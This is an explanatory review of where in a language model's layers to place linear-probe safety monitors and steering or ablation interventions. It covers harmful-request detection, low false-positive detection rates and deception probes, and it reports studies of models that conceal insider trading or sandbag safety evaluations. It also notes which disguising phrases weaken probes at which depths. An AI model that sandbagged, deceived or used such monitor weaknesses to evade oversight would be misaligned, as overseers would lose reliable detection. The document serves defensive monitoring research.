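# Where in a language model's depth to place safety monitors and safety interventions

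## What does it mean to place a monitor or an intervention at a layer?

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text by passing the text through a stack of similar processing blocks, called layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each piece of the text. A safety monitor placed at a layer checks that layer's numbers and raises a flag when they resemble the ones that harmful requests or deceptive answers produce. A safety intervention changes the numbers before the next layer uses them to make the model behave differently, for instance to make it refuse a request it would otherwise have answered.

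Monitors and interventions both have to be placed at some layer, and the same method can work at one layer and do almost nothing at another. The choice already matters in products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google runs monitors of this kind against cyber misuse in the public versions of its Gemini models. Outside researchers can only read or change the internals of models they can download. Most layer-by-layer evidence therefore comes from open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so applying it to the largest systems is an extrapolation.

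### One token's path through the model

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding step then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many of these studies use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer has two components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network, the MLP, then processes each token by itself. Neither component replaces the token's vector. Each computes an output and adds it. Leaving out some normalization steps, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions, where x is the token's vector at the start of the layer:

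x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x at the next layer = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The model draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The stream's value at a particular layer and token is called an activation, written h in the formulas below.

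In a 32-layer model, a monitor placed after layer 12 can read only what the embedding and the first 12 layers have written to the residual stream. An intervention at the same point affects layers 13 to 32 and, through attention, the processing of later tokens, but it cannot change what layers 1 to 12 have already computed for that token.

### Reading: the linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version for image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. A linear probe computes

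score = w·h + b

The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. If the activation h were two numbers long, (3, 4), with weights (2, −1) and constant −1, the score would be 6 − 4 − 1 = 1. A positive score is evidence of the property the probe is meant to detect.

Training a probe requires labeled texts, such as requests marked harmful or harmless. The researcher runs them through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and adjusts w and b so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible. This does not change the model. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, measures the mismatch with the standard penalty, log(1 + e^(−y·score)), where y is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. For a score of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the example is positive and 1.31 if it is negative. Running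 the trained probe takes little extra compute, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

An even simpler way to get w is the difference of means, which is the average activation over examples with the property minus the average over examples without it. It needs no training loop, but it ignores how widely the examples scatter around each average, which a trained probe can take into account.

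A request has many tokens but a monitor produces one verdict, so the researcher also has to choose a pooling rule, meaning which tokens to use and how to combine them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt; other studies use the last token alone or all of them. The choice can change the result. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared two ways of combining tokens at the same layer of the same models and got directions about 73 degrees apart. Strictly, then, a ranking of layers holds only for the pooling rule used to produce it.

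A linear probe can fail at an early layer even when the property is present there, because the property may be in a form that no linear probe can use. Alain and Bengio give the example of a lion photograph, whose raw bytes contain everything in the picture, though nobody could quickly spot the lion by reading them. A probe that works well shows that the information is there in a simple form, but it doesn't show that later layers use it.

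### Scoring a detector

A probe outputs a number, and the detector flags a case when that number is above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but lets more harmful cases through.

AUROC is the usual way to summarize a monitor's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

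For a deployed monitor, this number can be badly misleading. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day, and its monitor catches 90 of the harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor also flags 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At 0.05%, it flags 500 harmless requests, and about one flag in seven is correct. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the cases were attacks. At an attack rate of 0.1%, about one in 250 alerts from the same detector would be true.

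A stricter threshold reduces false positives but also misses more attacks, and AUROC does not show how many more. A detector that scores every harmful request above 95% of the harmless ones and below the other 5% has an AUROC of 0.95, yet it catches nothing at a 1% false positive rate. Real detectors do better than this, but they can still miss most attacks at that rate despite a high AUROC. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested a linear probe on Llama-2-7B against twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The probe's mean AUROC was 0.950. With false positives limited to 5%, it caught 71% of the attacks on average across the families, and with a 1% limit it caught 36%. Llorente-Saguer found the same pattern in a separate safety classifier of 9 billion parameters, which had an AUROC of 0.94 and a detection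 rate of 30% at a 1% false positive rate.

A monitor can exceed its false positive budget on prompts unlike those used to set its threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold by scoring a collection of harmless prompts and choosing the cut-off that leaves the permitted share above it. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% budget, ten remain above. When they used a 5% budget and a curated set of instructions, the linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Commercial targets are far stricter. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic set classifier thresholds to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system, which includes a probe, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Results at a 5% false positive rate are weak evidence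 of how well a monitor would work at such low rates, and AUROC results are even weaker evidence.

### Writing: steering and ablation

Steering adds a direction v to the activation while the model runs:

h becomes h + a·v

The number a sets the strength, and its sign determines whether steering moves h toward the behavior or away from it. Ablation instead removes the direction v by subtracting h's projection on v. If v has length 1, h becomes h − (v·h)v. For h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with a = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Researchers mostly use ablation to test whether a behavior depends on a direction, which it does if removing the direction makes the behavior disappear.

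The direction usually comes from a difference of means. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds it from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that shows a behavior, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other ends with the letter for the opposite behavior. Subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's cancels most of what the prompts share, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise. The method then adds the result at every token after the user's prompt.

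Steering strong enough to change the intended behavior tends to change other behavior too. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measures this side effect as the shift in the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences when steering is turned on. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measures it as lost accuracy on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

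Layers are also hard to compare because the typical length of the residual-stream vector changes with depth, so adding the same vector can be a large change at one layer and a small one at another. Sadeghi and Becker therefore scale the added vector to the length of the activation it modifies. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, choose the scale so that a = 1 moves the average example without the behavior exactly onto the average example with it. A comparison that does neither may partly reflect differences in the relative size of the added vector.

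### What a layer sweep measures

A layer sweep repeats one measurement at many layers. For detection, this is quick because one pass of each text through the model yields the activations of all layers. The researcher then fits a separate probe at each layer and scores it on held-out examples. The best of 32 probes will score well partly by luck, so the main result should come from examples that weren't used to choose the layer. Llorente-Saguer fits directions on 200 prompts, picks the layer by AUROC on 100 others, and reports results on a third set.

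Choosing where to intervene requires running the model again for every combination of layer and strength tested. Panickssery and colleagues steer at each layer in turn with multipliers of −1 and +1 and record how far the model's answers move. Raj starts the same way, which for a 32-layer model means 64 runs through the validation questions, and finds the layer with the widest gap between the two settings. Raj then searches a nine-layer window around that layer, with strengths from −2 to 2, and picks the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. At that layer, Raj looks for the strength that changes the behavior most while keeping the accuracy loss on three general tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then checks the fixed layer and strength on new data. Because the limit on accuracy loss applies only after the layer is chosen, another layer might offer a better balance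 between behavior change and accuracy.

"Best layer" thus has two meanings. In a detection sweep, it is the layer where a probe's scores best separate the examples. In an intervention sweep, it is the layer where a push changes the output most. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) plots the results as two curves over the same layers. The curves can peak at different layers because neither sweep measures what the other does.

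The result of an intervention also depends on how the change is measured. Bajwa and Poesio choose their steering layers using the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether a transcript shows the behavior, and separately have another model grade freely written replies. In one of their sycophancy tests, steering moved the verdict away from sycophancy but moved the graded replies strongly toward it.

A developer who wants both tools therefore has to choose which layers, and how many, to read from and write to. A probe can use the activations of one layer, or of several layers joined into one long vector. *Telling FIBS* fits a separate probe at each of six layers. For interventions, Panickssery and colleagues steer at a single layer, Bajwa and Poesio steer at five neighboring layers, and Arditi and colleagues ablate a direction at every layer.

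### Relative depth and the numbering of layers

Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers compare positions by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 12 of a 32-layer model has a relative depth of 37.5%, the same as layer 30 of an 80-layer model.

Papers differ in how they number layers and calculate relative depth. Sadeghi and Becker number layers from 0 and divide by the total, which puts layer 14 of 32 and layer 21 of 48 both at about 0.44 and would put the last layer of a 32-layer model at 0.97. Raj also numbers from 0 but divides by the total minus one, so the last layer is at exactly 1. Wang and colleagues likewise give layer 27, the last of 28, a depth of 1.00. Arditi and colleagues number from 1 and take the activation at the start of a layer, whereas Raj takes it at the end. The vector that leaves the twelfth block of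 a 32-layer model therefore belongs to layer 13 (41% depth) in Arditi and colleagues' numbering and layer 11 (35%) in Raj's.

Code can contain the same kind of error. Tehabsim and colleagues found that one jailbreak detector's released settings for Mistral compare each request with reference activations from one block away. Numbering differences may fully explain a gap of one or two layers between two papers, but they can't explain a gap of a quarter of the stack.

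## At which depths can harmful requests and harmful content be detected?

Probes can detect harmful requests at most depths of a language model. In the most detailed layer sweeps, they do best a little before the middle of the model, and a linear probe scores one or two points lower on one of the last layers. The test data affect the score much more than the layer does. The same kind of probe, on the same layer of the same model, can score 99% on one benchmark and 83% on another.

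Many of these studies report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful cases that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.69. F1 measures a detector's performance at one threshold, usually the default, so like AUROC, it gives little information about performance at low false positive rates.

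### Sweeps of single layers

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, fitted a linear probe at each of the 36 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Each probe classified texts from seven public benchmarks of labeled prompts and responses, using the layer's activations averaged over all tokens of a text. Probes at the middle layers outperformed the one at the final layer and reached the highest F1, about 79%. A guard model (a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe) built on Qwen3-4B scored 83.4%.

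Jiao and colleagues then combined the layers in a detector called SIREN. It keeps the numbers that each layer's probe weighted most heavily, scales them by how well that probe did on validation data, joins them into one vector and passes it to a small neural network. SIREN reached 86.7%, about 8 points above the best single layer. Some of that gain may come from using a nonlinear classifier rather than more layers, because the single-layer probes were linear. The scaling by layer contributed little, since treating all layers equally lowered the score by only 1.3 points in two smaller models.

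Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, give exact figures by layer. They trained probes on WildGuardMix, a set of about 87,000 labeled prompts, many of them written to get past safety training. Besides linear probes they tested polynomial ones, which add higher powers of several learned projections to the linear score:

score = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ, with k from 2 to 5

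The extra terms let the probe respond to combinations of numbers in the activation.

Oldfield and colleagues tried six layers, from 8 to 24, in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B. The linear probe's validation score was highest at layer 12 (95.5%) and lowest at layer 24 (94.2%). In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, they tried layers 10 to 30, and the score was again highest at layer 12 (96.4%), with the lowest at layer 30 (94.9%). They describe the best layers as middle to late in the Llama-3.2 family and slightly earlier in the 8B model. That description doesn't match their 3B results, where the best layer, 12 of 28, is also before the midpoint. They also tried two layers in each of three larger models, with 20 to 30 billion parameters, and the earlier layer had the better validation score every time, with every kind of probe they used.

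Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, cover a wider range of sizes, with nine models from three families that have about 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on prompts from seven safety benchmarks, reading the last token of the prompt before the model had written anything, and chose each model's best layer using part of the training data. Averaged over the nine models, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.941 and the final layer 0.933. The gap depended more on model family than on size. All three Gemma-2 models lost about 0.015 at the final layer, while Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing.

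The table gives the results for linear probes. The F1 figures are from validation data.

| Study | Model | Best layer (relative depth) | Loss at a late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 36 layers | Middle layers | Final layer scores lower |
| Oldfield and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, 28 layers | 12 (43%) | 1.3 F1 points at layer 24 (86%) |
| Oldfield and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | 12 (38%) | 1.4 F1 points at layer 30 (94%) |
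| Sim and Park | Llama 3, 1B / 8B / 70B | Chosen for each model | 0.005 / 0.000 / 0.005 AUROC at the final layer |
| Sim and Park | Gemma-2, 2B / 9B / 27B | Chosen for each model | 0.014 / 0.015 / 0.015 AUROC at the final layer |
| Sim and Park | Qwen3, 1.7B / 8B / 14B | Chosen for each model | 0.003 / 0.005 / 0.004 AUROC at the final layer |

These results suggest that a broad range of layers performs nearly as well as the best one, at least by F1 and AUROC. In Oldfield and colleagues' two Llama sweeps, every layer tested between about 30% and 60% depth scored within 0.6 F1 points of the best layer. Both sweeps start at about 30%, so they don't measure how quickly performance falls at shallower depths.

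The layers' scores are so close that which one ranks highest is partly luck. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) choose a layer by its AUROC on 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts. With a sample of that size, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.02, which is larger than any gap in the table. Scoring every layer on the same prompts cancels some of this noise, but a developer who repeated the procedure with new prompts could easily get a different layer.

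### Does the layer or the benchmark explain a high score?

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) read only the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and report F1 scores of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. The WildJailbreak score seems hard to reconcile with the idea that the final layer is a worse place to read than earlier layers.

Most of the explanation is the benchmark. WildJailbreak contains both plain and adversarial prompts, and Khatri and colleagues used only the plain ones, about 100,000 requests that make no attempt to hide what they want. On the other two benchmarks, the same layer and classifier design scored about 16 points lower. Reading every layer didn't help much there either. SIREN, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 83.8% on BeaverTails and 82.9% on AEGIS 2.0, practically the same as the final-layer probe. (SIREN's figures average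 the F1 for harmful and harmless texts, so differences of a point mean little.)

The choice of classifier probably matters too. Khatri and colleagues used a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on this model has about 4,000. In the sweep by Oldfield and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, moving from layer 12 to layer 30 lowered the linear probe's score by 1.4 points and the polynomial probe's by 0.8. The late layers apparently still contain much of the information, but in a form that is harder to use with a linear probe. A study with a large classifier will therefore tend to understate how much the choice of layer matters for a linear probe.

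Changing the data has a large effect in the other studies as well:

- The linear probe at layer 12 of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 95.5% on validation data to 84.6% on WildGuardMix's separate test set. That drop of 11 points is about eight times the difference between the best and worst layers.
- When Sim and Park left one benchmark out of training and tested on it, the average AUROC of the best single-layer probe fell from 0.941 to 0.842. Moving from the best layer to the final one had cost 0.008.
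- Ermellino and colleagues used the same selection procedure in every domain. Their F1 scores passed 0.90 for finance, regulation and law but were only in the mid-0.70s for social media.

Part of the problem is that datasets disagree about what is harmful, and moving a probe to another layer can't settle that. Oldfield and colleagues tested a linear probe that was trained on WildGuardMix and reads layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B. It flagged 12.5% of the prompts labeled harmless in ToxicChat and 33% of the texts labeled harmless in OpenAI's moderation set. One of the ToxicChat prompts labeled harmless is a request to see other users' prompts, which many developers would want a monitor to flag.

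The method used to derive a direction can also matter more than the layer the probe reads. Sim and Park compared trained linear boundaries with differences of means. They measured how far apart each method kept safe and unsafe prompts in the last third of the layers. On a benchmark left out of training, the trained boundaries kept 43% of the separation they had on the training data. The differences of means had much less separation to begin with but lost none of it on average. When combined across all layers, trained boundaries scored 0.954 on familiar benchmarks and differences of means scored 0.911, while both scored 0.889 on unfamiliar ones. A developer who expects unfamiliar traffic may gain more from testing both kinds of direction than from a finer layer sweep.

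### Why the earliest layers do worse

After the first layer, a token's vector still mostly describes the word itself, because attention has added information from the rest of the text only once. A probe there can detect the word "bomb", but it has much more trouble telling a request to build a bomb from a question about how a bomb squad works, since that depends on how the words fit together. Citing earlier research, Jiao and colleagues explain their results by saying that early layers hold information about words and grammar, middle layers hold meanings such as malicious intent, and the final layers turn toward predicting the next token.

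If this is right, early layers should do well when the words alone are enough to identify harm. A second layer-by-layer study of Qwen3-4B suggests that they do. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Liu, He and colleagues trained a small neural network at each layer to separate harmful from benign prompts. The probe on the embeddings learned nothing useful, but probes did well from the first layer onward and came close to a perfect AUROC in deeper layers. On the mixed benchmarks of Jiao and colleagues, no single layer of the same model exceeded an F1 of about 79%.

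The training data probably account for the difference. Liu and colleagues took their 1,000 harmful examples from descriptions of sexually explicit images. Their 1,000 benign examples were short sentences that GPT-4o wrote about the warmth and comfort of home. They meant the benign sentences to match the harmful prompts in structure, but the vocabulary of the two sets probably differs so much that a probe can separate them with little information about what the sentences mean. A sweep across layers on data like these makes the first layers look far more useful than they would be for real requests.

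Different ways of disguising a harmful request reduce detection at different layers. Liu and colleagues added phrases that present the content as fictional, artistic or otherwise innocent. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a phrase placed before the request left detection high in the early layers but sharply reduced it in the deeper ones. A phrase placed after the request reduced detection most in the middle layers. The effect may have differed because the probes read only the last token of the prompt, which an added ending changes.

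Liu and colleagues use this variation to choose layers for a combined detector called Sentinel. They rank the layers by AUROC and select from the top down, skipping any layer whose probe responds to the various disguises in nearly the same way as the probe of a layer already chosen. For Qwen3-4B, they selected layers 3, 4, 9, 12, 19, 24 and 31, which span most of the model's depth. The exact choice of layers does not seem critical, since replacing the best group with a weaker one lowered accuracy only from 0.932 to 0.903.

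### What happens at low false positive rates

Geometry-Lite, Sim and Park's detector, also reads every layer. At each layer it measures how far a prompt lies on the safe or unsafe side in three ways: by distance to the average safe and unsafe activations, by distance to the most similar training examples, and by the score of a linear probe. It then summarizes each measure's values across the layers with 13 numbers, such as the final value, the most unsafe value and the share of layers on the unsafe side. A linear classifier combines the resulting 39 numbers.

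Its AUROC is 0.955, only 0.014 higher than the best single layer's, but the difference in detection rate is larger at strict thresholds. The table shows the share of harmful prompts detected, averaged over the nine models.

| False positive rate | Best single layer, all benchmarks | Geometry-Lite, all benchmarks | Best single layer, hard benchmarks | Geometry-Lite, hard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
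| 5% | 69% | 75% | not listed here | 5 points higher |
| 3% | 56% | 64% | 34% | 38% |
| 1% | 34% | 41% | 20% | 21% |

Before comparing methods, Sim and Park set apart BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF as the hard benchmarks. On these, reading all layers has almost no advantage at a 1% false positive rate. The advantage isn't reliable on the full set of benchmarks either. For Gemma-2-27B, Geometry-Lite caught 29% of harmful prompts at that rate, while the best single layer caught 37%. Results also varied by several points between repeated runs, so the evidence for a gain is fairly good at false positive rates of 3% and 5% but weak at 1%. The commercial targets mentioned earlier are even stricter, at 0.1% or less.

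Sim and Park also tested which of the 39 numbers the detector needs. The numbers that describe which side of the boundary a prompt is on, and how far from it, gave an AUROC of 0.954 by themselves, compared with 0.900 for those that describe movement from one layer to the next. A harmful prompt typically scores as harmful at many layers in a row, which helps explain why so many layers are nearly as good as the best one.

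It is less clear whether they remain nearly as good at strict thresholds. Combining layers raised AUROC by only 0.014, but it raised detection at a 3% false positive rate by 8 percentage points. The Gemma-2 models lose 0.015 AUROC at their final layer, which could mean a similarly large drop in detection. Liu and colleagues measured detection by layer at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1% and found that it generally became stronger and steadier with depth, but they used the easy data described above. Developers should therefore compare candidate layers at the false positive rate they plan to use, on prompts like the ones they expect.

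Sentinel's accuracy can make it look more effective than it is. On a collection of 5,350 tweets and other texts that Liu and colleagues call Labelled, its accuracy is about 0.84 with each of the six models they tested. But the published precision and recall imply that about 84% of these texts are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would be just as accurate. They also imply that Sentinel, at its default threshold, flags between 91% and nearly 100% of the harmless texts, depending on the model. With false positives limited to 1%, it catches between 5% and 26% of the harmful texts. The guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B catches only 4% at the same limit. Sentinel catches 76% to 100% on three sets of prompts written for image generators, which are much closer to its training data.

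### Harmful prompts and harmful responses

Nearly all of this evidence concerns prompts. Sim and Park, Oldfield and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all read the model's activations before it begins to answer, when a monitor can still block the request outright. A response monitor instead has to classify text that the model is still writing, and an innocent-looking prompt can lead to a harmful answer.

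The layer sweep by Jiao and colleagues includes responses, but it averages them with prompts, so its peak in the middle layers may not hold for responses alone. BeaverTails provides slightly more evidence about responses because it labels each question together with its answer. On that benchmark, the final-layer probe by Khatri and colleagues scored 82.7%, and SIREN, which reads all layers of the same model, scored 83.8%. These scores give no sign that the final layer is a bad place to detect harmful responses, but the comparison is weak because they come from two studies with different classifiers.

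A detector trained on complete texts can monitor a response as the model writes it. Jiao and colleagues tested SIREN on reasoning traces (the working that some models write out before they answer) in which human annotators had marked where the content became harmful. At each new token, SIREN averaged the activations so far and produced a new score. It caught more harmful traces than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model built for this task, at the end of the harmful passage and at every later point tested, up to 256 tokens later. SIREN reads all layers at once, so the test does not show which layers a response monitor that uses less compute could rely on.

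Using response labels to judge a prompt monitor can also make every layer look worse than it is. When Sim and Park held out BeaverTails and ran their probes on only the prompts, the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.754 and none of their multi-layer methods got above 0.77. The labels depend partly on answers that weren't included in the probes' input, which probably limits the score at any depth.

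## At which depths can deception and sabotage be detected?

Probes can detect deception at depths from about a quarter of the way through a model to its last layers, but the best depth depends on the kind of lie. For example, moving a linear probe trained on simple instructed lies from layer 20 to layer 40 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, raises its AUROC from 0.12 to 0.94 on false denials of knowledge but lowers it from 0.93 to 0.34 on concealed insider trading. The probe scores almost the same at both layers on instructed lies, so a developer who tests only on those would miss both changes.

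### Why deception is harder to detect than harmful content

A request for bomb-making instructions can usually be recognized as harmful from its wording, but whether "I do not know the answer" is a lie depends on what the model knows. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. In one part of it, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, and the denial counts as a lie if other tests show that the model knows the answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) singles out 190 replies from Llama-3.3-70B that consist only of the sentence "I do not know the answer". Of these, 78 are lies and 112 are honest, although their text is identical.

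Labeling a reply as deceptive requires evidence of what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* accepts three kinds of evidence. The conversation may establish a fact, for instance through a tool result that the model then misreports. The model may state the fact once the researcher removes the pressure to deny it. Or someone may have trained the fact into the model. When the conversation establishes the fact, the same label works for any model, but the other two kinds of evidence usually have to be checked on each model.

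Models that researchers have trained to lie may not be lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that they hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the phrase without any belief about it. If a probe doesn't flag the statement as a lie, the results then count that as a failure even though the probe was correct.

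### Apollo's probes

In early 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, described a deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. The probe reads layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B, 28% of the way through the model, and much of the later work builds on it.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes training data for deception probes that consist of pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same true statement, but one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The probe reads all but the last five tokens of the statement, so it might read only "The blue whale is the", when the model could still finish the sentence truthfully or not. Because the statement is the same in both texts, the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed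 the activations. This is why Natarajan and colleagues think such probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the falsity of a claim.

Apollo's test scenarios are very different from the plain facts the probe was trained on. In some, the model conceals insider trading. In others, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging) or plays a character with a reason to lie. The probe still had an AUROC above 0.96 on insider trading and sandbagging.

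The detection rate of Apollo's probe is less certain. Apollo reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and after they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. In a separate reproduction, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.963 and a detection rate of 86.7% on the role-playing scenarios alone. The 1% false positive rate is for replies to ordinary instructions, which are much easier to distinguish from lies than honest replies given under the same pressure.

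### Does the layer matter as much as the kind of lie?

*Liars' Bench* includes a probe that reads layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B and was trained on the same kind of instructed pairs. Al Zami and colleagues used the same recipe to train a probe at layer 40. The table shows each probe's AUROC.

| Kind of lie | Layer 20 (25% depth) | Layer 40 (50% depth) |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, made to convince the user | 1.00 | 0.97 |
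| False answers to factual questions, on instruction | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Concealed insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Deliberately wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denials of hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.78 |

An AUROC of 0.12 means that the probe usually scores honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The average AUROC is 0.10 higher at layer 40 than at layer 20. This difference understates how much the layer matters for particular lies, since the large gain on denials and the large loss on insider trading mostly cancel out. The gap between the easiest and hardest kinds of lie is far larger, at 0.88 for layer 20 and 0.63 for layer 40.

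The best-known estimate of how much the layer matters calls for caution. It comes from Natarajan and colleagues, who trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, training facts, token choices and layers. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the layer explained 2.7%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the wording explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%.

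The Gemma sweep covered only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, roughly 48% to 74% depth, so it provides no evidence about earlier layers. Natarajan and colleagues compared three layers but wrote 57 pairs of instructions for the study as a whole, and a factor that varies more widely will tend to explain more of the variance. They scored the probes on 150 examples from three test sets. In all three, the prompt tells the model to lie or gives it an obvious reason to. The test sets did not include insider trading or denials of hazardous knowledge, the two cases that changed most between layers 20 and 40 of Llama.

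Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested a linear probe at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model. They chose 66% because Boxo and colleagues had found deception hardest to detect in early layers and easiest in the middle ones, with a slight decline later. The deeper layer raised the probe's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on the model's false claims about itself, and from 0.40 to 0.56 on a model that hides what it knows about the user's gender. But AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.31 on deliberately wrong answers to hazardous questions, and was about 0.13 at both depths on denials of hazardous knowledge.

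Moustafa and colleagues suggest that deeper layers may lose surface cues, such as signs of a harmful context, that help a linear probe detect lies about hazardous topics. The Llama results don't fit this explanation well, because the deeper layer worked better on both kinds of hazardous question. The two studies used different models, training data and exact depths, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

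How the researcher derives the direction also affects how much the layer matters. Al Zami and colleagues had Llama play 12 deceptive characters and 13 honest ones, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a detector. Between layers 20 and 40, its AUROC changed by at most 0.07 on any of the five kinds of lie, and on insider trading it stayed at 0.98 or above. But it scored only 0.64 and 0.71 on wrong answers to hazardous questions. The same kind of detector was less stable on Gemma-3-27B, where it averaged 0.90 at block 31 of 62 and 0.80 at block 34.

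### Nearly the same AUROC, very different detection

One of the detectors in *The Geometry of Lies* shows how misleading AUROC can be when choosing a layer. Al Zami and colleagues built it from four characters who know an answer but claim not to and six who are honest about what they know. They tested it on Llama's denials of hazardous knowledge, a set with 139 lies and 2,000 honest replies, and set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. They report balanced accuracy, which is

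balanced accuracy = (share of lies flagged + share of honest replies not flagged) / 2

A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5.

| Layer | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.890 | 0.533 |
| 40 | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| 44 | 0.908 | 0.757 |

The share of lies flagged minus the share of honest replies flagged equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. This difference is 82 percentage points at layer 40 but only 7 at layer 20, where the detector is almost useless at this threshold.

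A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every lie, because AUROC compares the lies only with the honest replies in the same set, while the threshold comes from ordinary conversations. Suppose the lies score between 3 and 4, the honest replies between 1 and 2, and the threshold is 5. The AUROC is then 1, but the detector catches nothing. Changing the layer can move all the scores up or down relative to the threshold without changing their order. The probe trained on instructed pairs is an extreme case. On the same denials, it has an AUROC of 0.936 at layer 40 and 0.967 at layer 36, but flags none of the 139 lies at either layer.

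Choosing a layer by AUROC can mean choosing one where the probe catches fewer lies. Averaged over the five kinds of lie, Al Zami and colleagues' own version of that probe has a higher AUROC at layer 40 than at layer 20 (0.778 against 0.697), but it catches only 28% of the lies at layer 40, compared with 49% at layer 20.

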